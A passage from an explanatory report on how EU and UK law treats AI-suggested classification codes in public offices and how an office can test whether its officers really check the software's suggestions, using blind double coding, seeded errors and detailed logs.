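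A shortlist complicates the comparison because the officer still has to choose, though the choice may not affect the outcome. The software might offer three descriptions of a jobseeker's main obstacle to finding work. If all three lead to limited support, the list has already determined the support, whichever description the officer picks. If they lead to different levels of support, the officer has more to decide. An office that wants to apply the SCHUFA reasoning to a list should therefore look at the consequences of each code on the list and at how often officers choose a code that isn't on it.

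A code that one organisation assigns and another relies on is the closest parallel to SCHUFA's position between consumer and bank. For example, a hospital's software might assign a diagnosis code without review, and an insurer might refuse cover to almost everyone with that code. On the Court's reasoning, assigning the code could be the decision that matters to the patient, even if the hospital regards it as an entry in its billing records. The gap in protection is smaller when one office runs the software and makes the final decision, because the office can be asked to explain both. The token-gesture test may then be the simpler way to reach the same result.

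The prohibition in Article 22 applies even if the person never invokes it. It has exceptions for decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by EU or national law with suitable safeguards, or based on explicit consent. A public office will usually need to rely on authorisation by law. The safeguards must include at least the right to obtain human intervention, to give one's point of view and to challenge the decision.

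The European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making* reports that the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824,990,000 for automatically deactivating drivers' accounts between 2018 and 2022 because of suspected fraud or low customer ratings. The authority specified that human review must be effective and able to change the outcome, according to Mondaq's *A New Sanction Against Uber Based On Automated Decision-Making*. Uber has appealed. The case is only a partial guide for coding offices because the authority found no meaningful human involvement, so it did not have to judge an officer who opens each case and nearly always accepts the suggested code.

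### The British test

Section 80 of the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* replaced Article 22 in the UK's version of the GDPR with four new articles. A decision is now solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone applying this test must consider, among other things, how far the decision was reached by profiling, the automated processing of personal data to evaluate someone. The Act does not define "meaningful", but ministers can settle particular kinds of case by regulation.

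Erskine-Fox writes in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world* that the new articles apply from 5 February 2026 and are not retroactive. The official text of the parallel rules for law enforcement, *Automated individual decision-making* (2018), gives the same start date.

The Act sets a much weaker test for the intelligence services. Their decisions count as entirely automated only if the process gives no human an opportunity to accept, reject or influence them. An officer who clicks "accept" without reading the file had that opportunity, so the decision would not count as entirely automated. It should still fail the general test, because "meaningful" has to require more than the opportunity to click.

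The ICO's interpretation is more detailed. In the ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM* (2026), where ADM stands for automated decision-making, the human reviewer should:

- assess the decision at a point when the review can affect the outcome;
- be able to influence that outcome;
- have the discretion and authority to change it;
- have suitable training in the system's logic, outputs, limitations and risks;
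- take into account the relevant data and factors.

The reviewer should meet these criteria for every decision about a person, and the organisation should keep a record of how the human was involved. Spot checks are not enough, though a random sample may be an excellent way to measure errors. If a benefits office lets software assign the decisive code in 600 of 1,000 claims, and an officer reviews a random 30 of the 600, the other 570 decisions are still solely automated.

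Under the same guidance, entering data for the system to process is not enough to make a decision human. This matters for officers who use most of their judgement to word the description or select answers, and then leave the result unchanged.

The ICO also separates automated decisions from the automatic application of a rule that a person has already set, such as a shop's list of accepted payment cards. Once someone has a code, converting it into a payment or a level of support may only require looking it up in a table. The evaluation happens earlier, when the code is chosen. If software chose the code and nobody weighed that choice, an official who later applies the table correctly has probably not supplied the missing judgement.

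The UK and the EU now treat a decision that fails the test quite differently. *UK ICO consults on draft automated decision-making guidance*, from Inside Privacy, quotes the ICO as saying that the UK has moved from a prohibition with exceptions to "a right of challenge with safeguards". A British office can usually automate a significant decision openly if it tells people, lets them make representations and contest the result, and provides human intervention on request. An EU office without a suitable exception has a stronger incentive to keep an officer in the process, even if that officer has little influence.

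The UK rules are stricter for sensitive data, including health data such as diagnosis codes. A solely automated decision that uses such data and significantly affects someone needs either the person's explicit consent, or a basis in contract or law together with a substantial public interest. If software derives a disability code from medical notes and the code determines a benefit, safeguards alone would not make the decision lawful.

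The ICO published its guidance as a draft on 31 March 2026. Under *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026), the previous version stays in place until the new one is final. The consultation closed on 29 May, and the regulator planned to finish the guidance over the summer, according to Mondaq's *The UK ICO's New Statutory Duty To Produce An AI Code*. By November the ICO had become the Information Commission, and its *AdTech 3.0* (2026) report still listed guidance on AI and automated decisions as forthcoming. A statutory code, which courts will have to take into account, is not expected before 2027. The five criteria are therefore good evidence of how the regulator reads the Act, but they are not yet settled rules.

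### Which coding tools are high-risk under the AI Act

The EU's AI Act of 2024 regulates the tool as well as the decision. Its heaviest duties fall on high-risk systems, many of which it lists by purpose in Annex III. Article 14 requires developers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, and disregard or reverse that output. They must also be able to remain aware of automation bias. The article links this bias in particular to systems that make recommendations for human decisions, and a tool that produces a shortlist for a high-risk use is one of these.

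Article 14 also requires oversight to be effective. General warnings changed little in the experiments, so putting one beside each code would probably not be enough.

Article 26 covers deployers, the Act's term for organisations that use high-risk systems. They must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and support them. They must also monitor the system and retain any logs they control for at least six months. *EU digital laws mapping the interplays EU AI Act* adds that deployers must inform people when such a system makes or helps make decisions about them, and that some deployers must assess its effect on fundamental rights before first using it.

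These duties do not yet apply to the systems in Annex III. The *Digital Omnibus on AI* (European Parliament and Council of the European Union, 2026) amended the Act in July 2026. The National Law Review reports that the amendment entered into force on 27 July and moved the start date for Annex III systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027.

Whether a coding tool is on the list depends on what it is for. Annex III includes systems that public authorities use to evaluate whether people are eligible for essential public benefits and services, and the Act's introductory recitals mention support after loss of employment as an example. It also covers law enforcement, but a recital excludes tools meant for the administrative proceedings of customs authorities from that category. The table gives a likely classification for six uses of suggested codes:

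| Use of the code | Likely status | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Tariff code for a commercial shipment | Not high-risk | Ordinary customs administration is not on the list |
| Occupation code in a labour survey | Not high-risk | The code feeds a total and decides nothing about the respondent |
| Diagnosis code for hospital payment | Usually not high-risk | The payment goes to the hospital and leaves the patient's entitlement unchanged |
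| Diagnosis code that decides a disability benefit | Probably high-risk | The tool helps evaluate eligibility |
| Jobseeker category that decides support | Probably high-risk | The tool evaluates the person and affects access to a public service |
| Occupation code used to match jobseekers with vacancies | Uncertain | It may only organise records, or it may filter candidates |

The same software can fall into a different category when an office puts it to a new use. For example, an office that uses a survey-coding tool to decide who gets training has changed the tool's intended purpose. If the new purpose is high-risk, the office takes on the developer's duties as well as its own.

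Article 6(3) exempts systems that fall under Annex III but pose no significant risk, for example because they do not materially influence decisions. The exemption covers narrow procedural tasks and tasks that only prepare for an assessment. Examples in the recitals include turning unstructured data into structured data and sorting incoming documents into categories. Taken literally, these examples describe coding, which turns a sentence into an official category.

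The argument for the exemption is good if an officer later makes a full assessment and the code only helps to find the file. It is much weaker if the code determines the outcome, because converting the text to a category is then the assessment. The exemption is also unavailable to any Annex III system that profiles people. A tool that predicts how hard it will be to find someone work does profile people, though one that only translates "keeps the accounts" into an occupation code might not.

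Article 6(3) of the AI Act is in tension with SCHUFA, in which the Court refused to let a company escape Article 22 of the GDPR by calling its score preparatory. A developer could describe a tool as preparatory under the AI Act while officers follow it so closely that its output is a decision under the GDPR. The AI Act's condition about material influence can reconcile the two laws, because a suggestion that officers draw strongly on materially influences the decision, and the exemption should then not apply. But the developer assesses the tool before putting it on the market, when it may not know how officers will use it. IAPP's *A view from Brussels* describes joint guidelines on the two laws that the European Commission and the data protection authorities were preparing in 2026.

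### A company's goods and a jobseeker's category

If a customs officer accepts a wrong code from an AI tool for a company's €200,000 shipment, and the duty is three percentage points too high, the company overpays €6,000. The GDPR protects natural persons, so Article 22 gives the company no right to a human decision, however quickly the officer accepted the code. The tool is also probably not high-risk under the AI Act.

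The company still has another kind of legal protection. Under the EU's customs code, it can learn the grounds for an adverse decision, respond to them and appeal. A tribunal can examine the goods and read the tariff notes for itself. The company can win by showing that another heading fits better, so the tribunal does not need to know whether the officer thought about the case.

If a private buyer imports the same goods, data protection law might apply. The ICO lists determining tax liabilities among decisions with legal effects, and customs duty is a similar charge. But the ICO also expects a decision to involve some evaluation of personal information, and the code for a phone film depends on the film, not its buyer, so the buyer would have an arguable case at best.

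An employment office that puts a jobseeker in a category with limited support is evaluating that person, and the consequences can easily be significant. In the EU, if an officer accepts the suggested category without weighing the file, the office breaches Article 22 unless a law authorises automation and provides safeguards. In the UK, the office would have to offer the four safeguards and might still be in breach if it had relied on health data. From December 2027, an EU office would probably also have duties under the AI Act.

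Even where a jobseeker can appeal, the appeal helps them less than it helps an importer. A tribunal can test a tariff code against the tariff's headings and binding notes. It has no comparable text for testing whether a person is "hard to place", and if that person later fails to find work, the category may be the cause, because it reduced their support. The jobseeker therefore depends more on someone having considered the case properly at the start.

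Data protection law therefore fits the two cases reasonably well, although it does not cover some large losses. Its weakness is that the jobseeker's protection depends on an officer doing something that may be hard to do and is hard to prove.

### Green's objection and the replies to it

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Ben Green (2022) reviews 41 policies that call for human oversight. Some restrict solely automated decisions, some stress that officials may depart from the software's advice, and some require human involvement to be meaningful. All assume that people can recognise bad advice and correct it. Green argues that the evidence mostly shows they can't do this reliably.

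He also argues that the rules let an agency that wants to use a flawed tool answer critics by saying that an official makes the final decision. The rules then give the tool legitimacy without making it safer. If something goes wrong, the blame tends to fall more on the official who accepted the suggestion than on the managers who bought the software or the company that built it.

The argument applies well to suggested codes. An office could give its officers full authority, train them and record every click, yet they might still accept most of the wrong codes that look plausible. An officer would appear to be responsible for each decision. The office might even have chosen software it would have considered too inaccurate for full automation, because it was counting on officers to catch the errors.

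Green would replace trust in individual oversight with institutional oversight, rather than simply remove the officials. An agency would first have to justify using an algorithm at all and produce evidence that the planned human oversight works. The public and its representatives would review this justification and evidence before the agency could go ahead.

The face-matching and New Taipei results suggest that "people can't do it" is too broad. Oversight seems to work for some errors and some designs, so a rule requiring it can sometimes be effective. But an office can't know in advance whether oversight will work in its own case, which supports Green's demand for evidence.

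A stronger reply is that existing duties to test and document can supply evidence for the oversight rule's untested assumption that human review corrects errors. Under the GDPR's accountability principle, as the CJEU notes, an organisation must be able to show that it complies. The ICO draft calls for a record of how the human was involved, and the AI Act adds monitoring and logs for high-risk systems. A regulator could read these duties together and reject "an officer reviews every case" unless the office can show that the reviews change wrong outcomes.

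An office can also produce records as a formality. A log entry reading "reviewed by officer" shows only that someone pressed a button, and a pasted justification shows little more. The ICO's *ADM impact assessment* (2026) points to evidence that organisations implement meaningful human involvement inconsistently. Documentation answers Green's objection only if it includes results, such as how many wrong suggestions officers corrected and how many correct ones they replaced with wrong codes.

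Even good test results would answer only part of the objection. If officers correct 60% of wrong suggestions, that may justify the tool as a whole, but it doesn't help a person whose wrong code was among the other 40%. Data protection law requires human involvement in each decision, while tests measure many decisions together, so the office also needs a way for individuals to challenge their codes. Timing also remains in dispute, because Green wants the evidence before an agency adopts the tool, while monitoring and logs mostly produce it after the codes have already affected people.

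## How to test whether officers check the suggestions

Suppose a tool's first suggestion is right in 95% of cases and an officer overrides 5% of its suggestions. In 1,000 cases, that makes 50 wrong suggestions and 50 changes. A careful officer might change exactly the 50 wrong codes and could end with every code right. An officer who changed codes at random would, on average, change only 2.5 of the wrong codes and replace 47.5 right ones with wrong ones. About 90% of the codes would then be right, compared with 95% if the office accepted every suggestion.

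### What the override rate can show

Let $f$ be the share of first suggestions that are right, $a$ the share of right suggestions that officers change, and $b$ the share of wrong suggestions that they change. Then

$$\text{override rate} = f\,a + (1-f)\,b.$$

Even an office that knows $f$ can't work out both $a$ and $b$ from one override rate, but it can work out an upper limit on $b$, which is the override rate divided by $1-f$. If 5% of suggestions are wrong and officers override 1% of all suggestions, they changed at most a fifth of the wrong ones. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), on the oversight of software testing, gives the extreme case: an operator who never overrides a machine known to make errors is not reviewing it. A high override rate, however, doesn't show that officers are catching the errors.

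The override rate also depends on which cases officers see. Pedersen, Johansen and colleagues (2023), in *More efficient manual review of automatically transcribed tabular data*, describe software that read handwritten occupation codes from the 1950 Norwegian census with about 97% accuracy. Reviewers corrected 62.8% of the 90,000 readings they checked, because the team had sent them mostly the readings with the lowest confidence. An office can therefore compare two officers' override rates only if it assigns their cases at random.

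### Final codes and coding times

An office that scores its software against officers' final codes has the same problem as the Kaohsiung trial, because officers chose those codes after seeing the suggestions. *Quality Control of Coding Operations at Statistics Sweden* (Lyberg, 1986) gives the agency's rule of thumb that a checker who sees the first coder's codes leaves about half of the errors unchanged. If 10% of suggestions are wrong and officers miss half of them, the final codes differ from the suggestions in only 5% of cases, so the software appears 95% accurate, and it would appear 100% accurate if officers accepted every suggestion without checking.

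Harris and French (1980), in *A Methodological Study of Quality Control Procedures for Mortality Medical Coding*, measured how seeing earlier codes affected experts' checks of American death certificates. An expert who worked without seeing earlier codes put the original coders' error rate at 4.27%, after an adjustment for her own errors. An expert who saw two earlier sets of codes put it at 3.05%. Some of the gap may be legitimate, since an expert may accept a defensible code she is shown even if she would have chosen another herself.

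In the Norwegian project, pairs of reviewers gave the same answer for 86.4% of images, and Pedersen and colleagues concluded that one reviewer was enough. But both reviewers had seen the software's reading, and in about 34% of images both kept it, which is weak evidence. Their agreement on another 53% of images is more convincing, because both typed the same correction.

Coding time is just as hard to interpret. An experienced officer may rightly accept "Bricklayer" for "brickie" in two seconds, but a careless officer accepts everything that quickly. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), a new interface for checking an AI system's work helped people find errors faster and made them more confident, but had no meaningful effect on their accuracy. It is a little more informative to compare an officer's times on easy and difficult cases. An officer who takes four seconds whether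 the top two codes are at 48% and 45% or at 90% and 8% probably isn't using the difference.

### Measuring both kinds of reliance

Researchers call reliance appropriate when people can tell right advice from wrong and act on the difference. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) defines over-reliance as accepting wrong advice and under-reliance as rejecting right advice. Schemmer and colleagues proposed a separate measure for each, which *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) sets out. Both require the person to decide once before seeing the advice and again afterwards:

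$$\text{RAIR} = \frac{\text{wrong first answers changed to the right advice}}{\text{wrong first answers where the advice was right}}$$

$$\text{RSR} = \frac{\text{right first answers kept against wrong advice}}{\text{right first answers where the advice was wrong}}$$

RAIR stands for relative AI reliance and RSR for relative self-reliance. Both leave out cases where the person's first answer already matched the advice, because these don't clearly show whether the person relied on the system (*Knowing About Knowing*, 2023).

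Suppose officers code 1,000 descriptions, see the software's first suggestion, and then settle on a final code:

| Officer's first code | Software's suggestion | Cases | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 620 | Officers keep the right code |
| Wrong | Right | 180 | Officers switch in 108 (RAIR = 60%) |
| Right | Wrong | 80 | Officers keep their code in 60 (RSR = 75%) |
| Wrong | Wrong | 120 | Counted in neither ratio |

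The officers got 788 codes right, plus any they found among the last 120, while the software alone would have got 800 right. The officers lost 72 right codes by rejecting correct suggestions and only 20 by following wrong ones, so a campaign against automation bias would address the smaller of these two losses.

The 120 cases in the last row matter more in coding than in a yes-or-no task. An officer and a tool that are both wrong must agree when there are only two possible answers, but they can choose different wrong codes when there are hundreds. *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2024) counts refusing advice as appropriate if the advice would not have improved the answer, but an officer who refuses one wrong code and keeps another has still made an error. An office should report these cases separately.

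A single overall score can hide a drop in how often people reject wrong advice. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), explanations raised the overall share of appropriate decisions by 2.1 and 3.8 percentage points in two comparisons. Yet people rejected wrong advice 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference that was not significant. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) found that RAIR and RSR can move in opposite directions. People who saw explanations with examples had a higher RAIR than those who saw only the features behind the advice, but a lower RSR than those who saw no explanation. An office whose tool displays precedents could see both effects.

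When officers don't choose a code before seeing the suggestions, an office can still measure how many correct suggestions they keep, how many wrong ones they reject, and how many wrong ones they replace with the correct code. To do this, it has to know which suggestions were wrong.

### Blind double coding

In blind double coding, other officers code the same case without seeing the suggestions or the first officer's choice. An office could do it as follows:

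1. After officers finish a batch, draw a random sample of all its cases, including any that the software coded automatically.
2. Give two other officers the original description and file, with the shortlist and final code hidden.
3. If the two agree, use their code as the reference code. If they differ, ask a third officer to code the case blind, and refer it to an expert if all three differ.
4. Compare the reference code with the software's first suggestion, the rest of the shortlist and the first officer's final code.

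This estimates the accuracy of both the software and the officers on the office's own cases, and it also finds what the software left out. *From Process to Evidence* (2026) notes that nothing in an AI-drafted legal document shows that an authority is missing, so a lawyer can find the gap only by redoing the work. The same applies to a diagnosis missing from the codes suggested for a hospital record.

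The US National Center for Health Statistics was already using this method in the 1970s. Two more coders independently coded a tenth of each batch of death certificates. If the original coder's error rate was above 5%, another coder redid the whole batch.

The test mainly takes staff time. If two officers code 500 cases blind and agree on 55% of the occupation codes, a third officer has to code the other 225 blind, for a total of 1,225 codings. At the French coders' average of 83.5 seconds per code by hand, that takes about 28 hours, plus the expert's time.

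The main risk is treating the majority's code as certainly right. When two of the three death-certificate coders agreed and one differed, an independent expert supported the majority in only about 80% of cases and the minority in 23%, sometimes accepting both. A single blind coder is an even weaker standard. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) points out that one label per case from a person of unknown reliability generally can't establish accuracy. For French victimisation surveys, *A human-in-the-loop method for classifying short survey free-text responses* (2026) treats the model as an additional coder and compares its agreement with two independent people to their agreement with each other, which is a reasonable approach when the right code is disputed.

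Blind coding also yields few wrong suggestions if the software is good. With 95% accuracy, a sample of 500 contains about 25 wrong suggestions. If officers rejected 15 of them, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate at which they reject wrong suggestions would run from about 40% to 80%.

### Seeded errors

An office can plant wrong suggestions to have more of them to study. It takes cases for which experts have already agreed on a code, puts a wrong code first on the list, and mixes the cases into ordinary work. The right code should appear lower on the list in some of these cases. In others it should be missing, to test whether officers search the classification themselves.

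Suppose officers catch 60 of 100 seeded errors. The usual approximation for a 95% interval gives

$$0.60 \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.60 \times 0.40}{100}} = 0.60 \pm 0.096,$$

or roughly 50% to 70%. Halving the margin would take 400 seeded errors. The calculation treats every decision as independent. If ten officers each saw ten errors and some were consistently more careful than others, the interval would be wider. It says very little about individuals, because an officer who caught six of ten could have a true rate anywhere from 26% to 88%.

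The type of errors used in the test can matter as much as their number. The 60 catches might consist of 38 out of 40 absurd codes, such as a crop labourer's code for an accounts job, and 22 out of 60 codes that closely resemble the right one. If 90% of the software's real errors are near misses, officers would catch about 42% of them rather than 60%. The office should therefore copy real software errors found through blind coding.

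Airports already run such tests on live work by projecting stored images of weapons onto X-rays of passengers' bags. Screeners get frequent feedback on what they detected. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022), in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, found that screeners at one European airport detected 88% of these images on average. But 51 screeners who rated a sample of the images judged that 34% had visible flaws or showed an unrealistic scenario. If screeners recognise planted images by their flaws, the 88% overstates how well they would find a real weapon.

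A test that plants wrong codes should not count a changed code as a caught error, because an officer can reject the planted code and enter another wrong one. In a study by Biro and colleagues, doctors reviewed AI drafts of replies to patients, some with planted errors. They submitted 35% to 45% of the erroneous drafts unedited, according to epocrates. PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* reports that they missed two thirds of the erroneous messages on average. If both summaries are accurate, doctors similarly edited roughly a quarter of the faulty drafts without fixing the error.

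An office can't exempt its experienced staff from testing either. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI system. The most experienced radiologists were right 82.3% of the time when the suggestion was right and 45.5% of the time when it was wrong. Those rates may not hold in practice, because the experimenters gave ten right suggestions first and then made 12 of the next 40 wrong.

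Frequent errors can also make people more alert. Airports plant test weapons partly because people miss more of the things they rarely see. An office that wants to measure ordinary behaviour should plant few errors, perhaps 100 among 10,000 cases. It also needs matched cases with correct suggestions, since an officer who rejects everything would catch every planted error. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in psychology papers and found that individual AI reviewers caught between 30 and 71. The test did not measure false alarms, so the top scorer may also have raised the most unfounded objections.

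The main risk is that a seeded code reaches a real file and someone loses a benefit or pays extra duty on a shipment. The software should hold each seeded case when the officer saves it, restore the agreed code, and release the case only after a second check confirms the correction. If the officer entered a different code, an expert should look at it first, because the officer may have found a mistake in the reference. Urgent cases should be excluded. Using copies of closed cases is safer still, although officers may recognise them and the work produces nothing new. Lyberg describes such a "master set" of cases with known codes, which an agency can use for training and to check whether a coder's performance is getting worse.

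The ICO's *Human review* lists a different kind of deception, "mystery shopping", in which reviewers receive misleading information if they disagree with the AI system. Taken literally, this would test whether reviewers abandon a sound objection under pressure, whereas seeded errors test whether they object in the first place.

### Randomly changing what officers see

The software can withhold the list in a random 5% of cases, while still recording what it would have shown, to test how much the list influences officers. Suppose officers enter the software's first code in 80% of cases when they see the list and in 55% when they don't. The 25-point difference estimates the list's influence without any reference codes. An acceptance rate alone can't provide this evidence for the legal dispute over whether officers merely follow a score.

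The list may make officers' choices better or worse, so the office should also blind-code some cases from both groups. The list is useful if it moves more officers from wrong codes to right ones than from right to wrong.

If a list saves about 21 seconds per case, as in the French trial, hiding it in 500 of 10,000 cases adds only about three hours of work. The ethical concern may be greater, because if the tool improves accuracy, some people get worse codes for the sake of the test. Where a code affects someone's rights, another officer can recode the case with the list before the decision takes effect.

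The assignment has to be random. *Poetic or Prosaic?* compares a baseline period, when doctors did not see AI-drafted replies, with a staged rollout. In that design, as in Kaohsiung, other changes over time can look like effects of the software.

Randomising the order of the codes, as described earlier, measures how much position affects officers' choices, and it reduces accuracy only slightly if the leading codes are nearly tied. Delaying the list tests whether officers choose differently when they have time to read the description first. A ten-second delay in 1,000 cases adds at most 2.8 hours. However, officers may spend those seconds on something else, and the delay leaves no record of what they thought.

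### Recording a first judgement

Officers can record their own choice by entering a code before the list appears, then keeping or changing it after they see the suggestions. Together with reference codes, the two codes are enough to calculate RAIR and RSR. They also separate errors officers made before seeing the list from errors the software introduced.

Having officers choose a code before seeing the list takes little extra time if it is limited to a random tenth of cases, but it also changes the task. Some officers will defend the code they have already entered. Others, knowing that help is coming, will type the first code that comes to mind, and their later switches would make the software look more helpful than it is. The office can check for careless first choices by comparing their accuracy with that of codes from cases in which officers never saw a list. If the first choices are clearly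 less accurate, officers are probably not making them seriously.

### How accepted codes become training data

Many tools are trained on officers' final codes, so wrong suggestions that officers accept can enter the training data as correct answers. Suppose 1,000 people describe their work as keeping accounts, and their full files show that half are bookkeepers (3433) and half are accounting clerks (4121). The software suggests the clerk's code for all 1,000. Officers correct 200 of the 500 wrong suggestions, so the final data contain 800 clerks and 200 bookkeepers.

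The next version learns from these codes and gives the clerk's code a probability of 80%. Officers who see that figure correct only 100 of the next 500 errors, so 900 people are coded as clerks and 100 as bookkeepers. If the office checks calibration against the final codes, suggestions shown at 80% will have matched the final code 90% of the time. The software will appear too cautious, although the clerk's code was right for only half of the people.

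Frequent retraining speeds up this loop. *Learning from Accountants* (2026), a post whose author works with the invoice-coding company PredictAP, describes how the company retrains its models daily on customers' corrections, and warns that a system that learns too quickly may pick up human mistakes. In the bookkeeping example, though, the corrections are right, and the damage comes from the errors that officers accepted.

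A blind sample breaks the loop because its coders never saw the suggestion. If the office blind-codes 200 of the second thousand cases from the full files, it will find about 100 bookkeepers. It can keep some of the 200 cases to test each new version and use the rest in training. Because there are few blind cases, the office needs to give them extra weight in training or use them to correct the other labels. Here, 400 of the 900 people labelled as clerks are bookkeepers, so the office could train the model to treat each clerk label as having a 56% chance of being right.

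A random sample will contain few rare codes. A code that covers 0.1% of jobs would appear, on average, once in every 1,000 blind cases. The office can sample more heavily from cases where a rare code was a candidate, then weight the results to correct for this when it calculates overall accuracy. The blind coders should also include people who don't use the tool every day, since regular users may have learned to choose the codes it tends to suggest.

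### What to log and put in the contract

The ICO expects organisations to log overrides with the reasons for them. A log of overrides alone would omit every wrong suggestion that an officer accepted. For each case, including accepted ones, the log should hold:

- the original description and any later edits;
- every candidate code, with its order and score, and whether the screen pre-selected one;
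- the versions of the software and the classification;
- the officer's first choice, final choice and any reason given;
- the times at which the case opened, the list appeared and the officer made each choice;
- whether the officer opened the notes or searched outside the list;
- whether the case was part of a test, hidden from the officer until it is over;
- any later correction from blind coding, an appeal or an audit.

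With these records, an analyst can reconstruct what the officer saw. If the log holds only the first suggestion and the final code, the analyst can't tell whether the right code was third on the list or missing from it.

An office that buys its software has to ask for such a log before it signs the contract. *Human-AI Interaction Requirements in Public Sector Procurements* (Abbasi, Mikkonen and colleagues, 2026) proposes turning principles such as human oversight into contract clauses that a buyer can test. Its example requires that an officer can override every recommendation and that the system logs both the recommendation and the final decision. The proposal is conceptual, and the paper leaves practical testing to later work. If the system offers a shortlist, the clause should also require it to log the whole list and the officer's first choice.

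The contract should also give the office the right to export the log in a usable format and to hide, reorder or delay lists without asking the supplier each time. If the office plans to use seeded errors, the supplier should first show that the software stops them all from reaching a live file. The AI Act's six-month minimum for keeping logs is too short for software retrained once a year, so the contract should set a longer period.

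Abbasi and colleagues recommend acceptance tests with representative users before deployment. A coding office could ask its own officers to work through cases with seeded errors and matched correct suggestions, and repeat the test after each major update. If the contract requires officers to catch at least half of the errors, it should also specify how certain the result must be. Officers who catch 55 of 100 errors meet the target in the test, but their true rate could easily be 46%. The supplier should not have access to the blind test cases, because software trained on them would score well whether or not it had improved.
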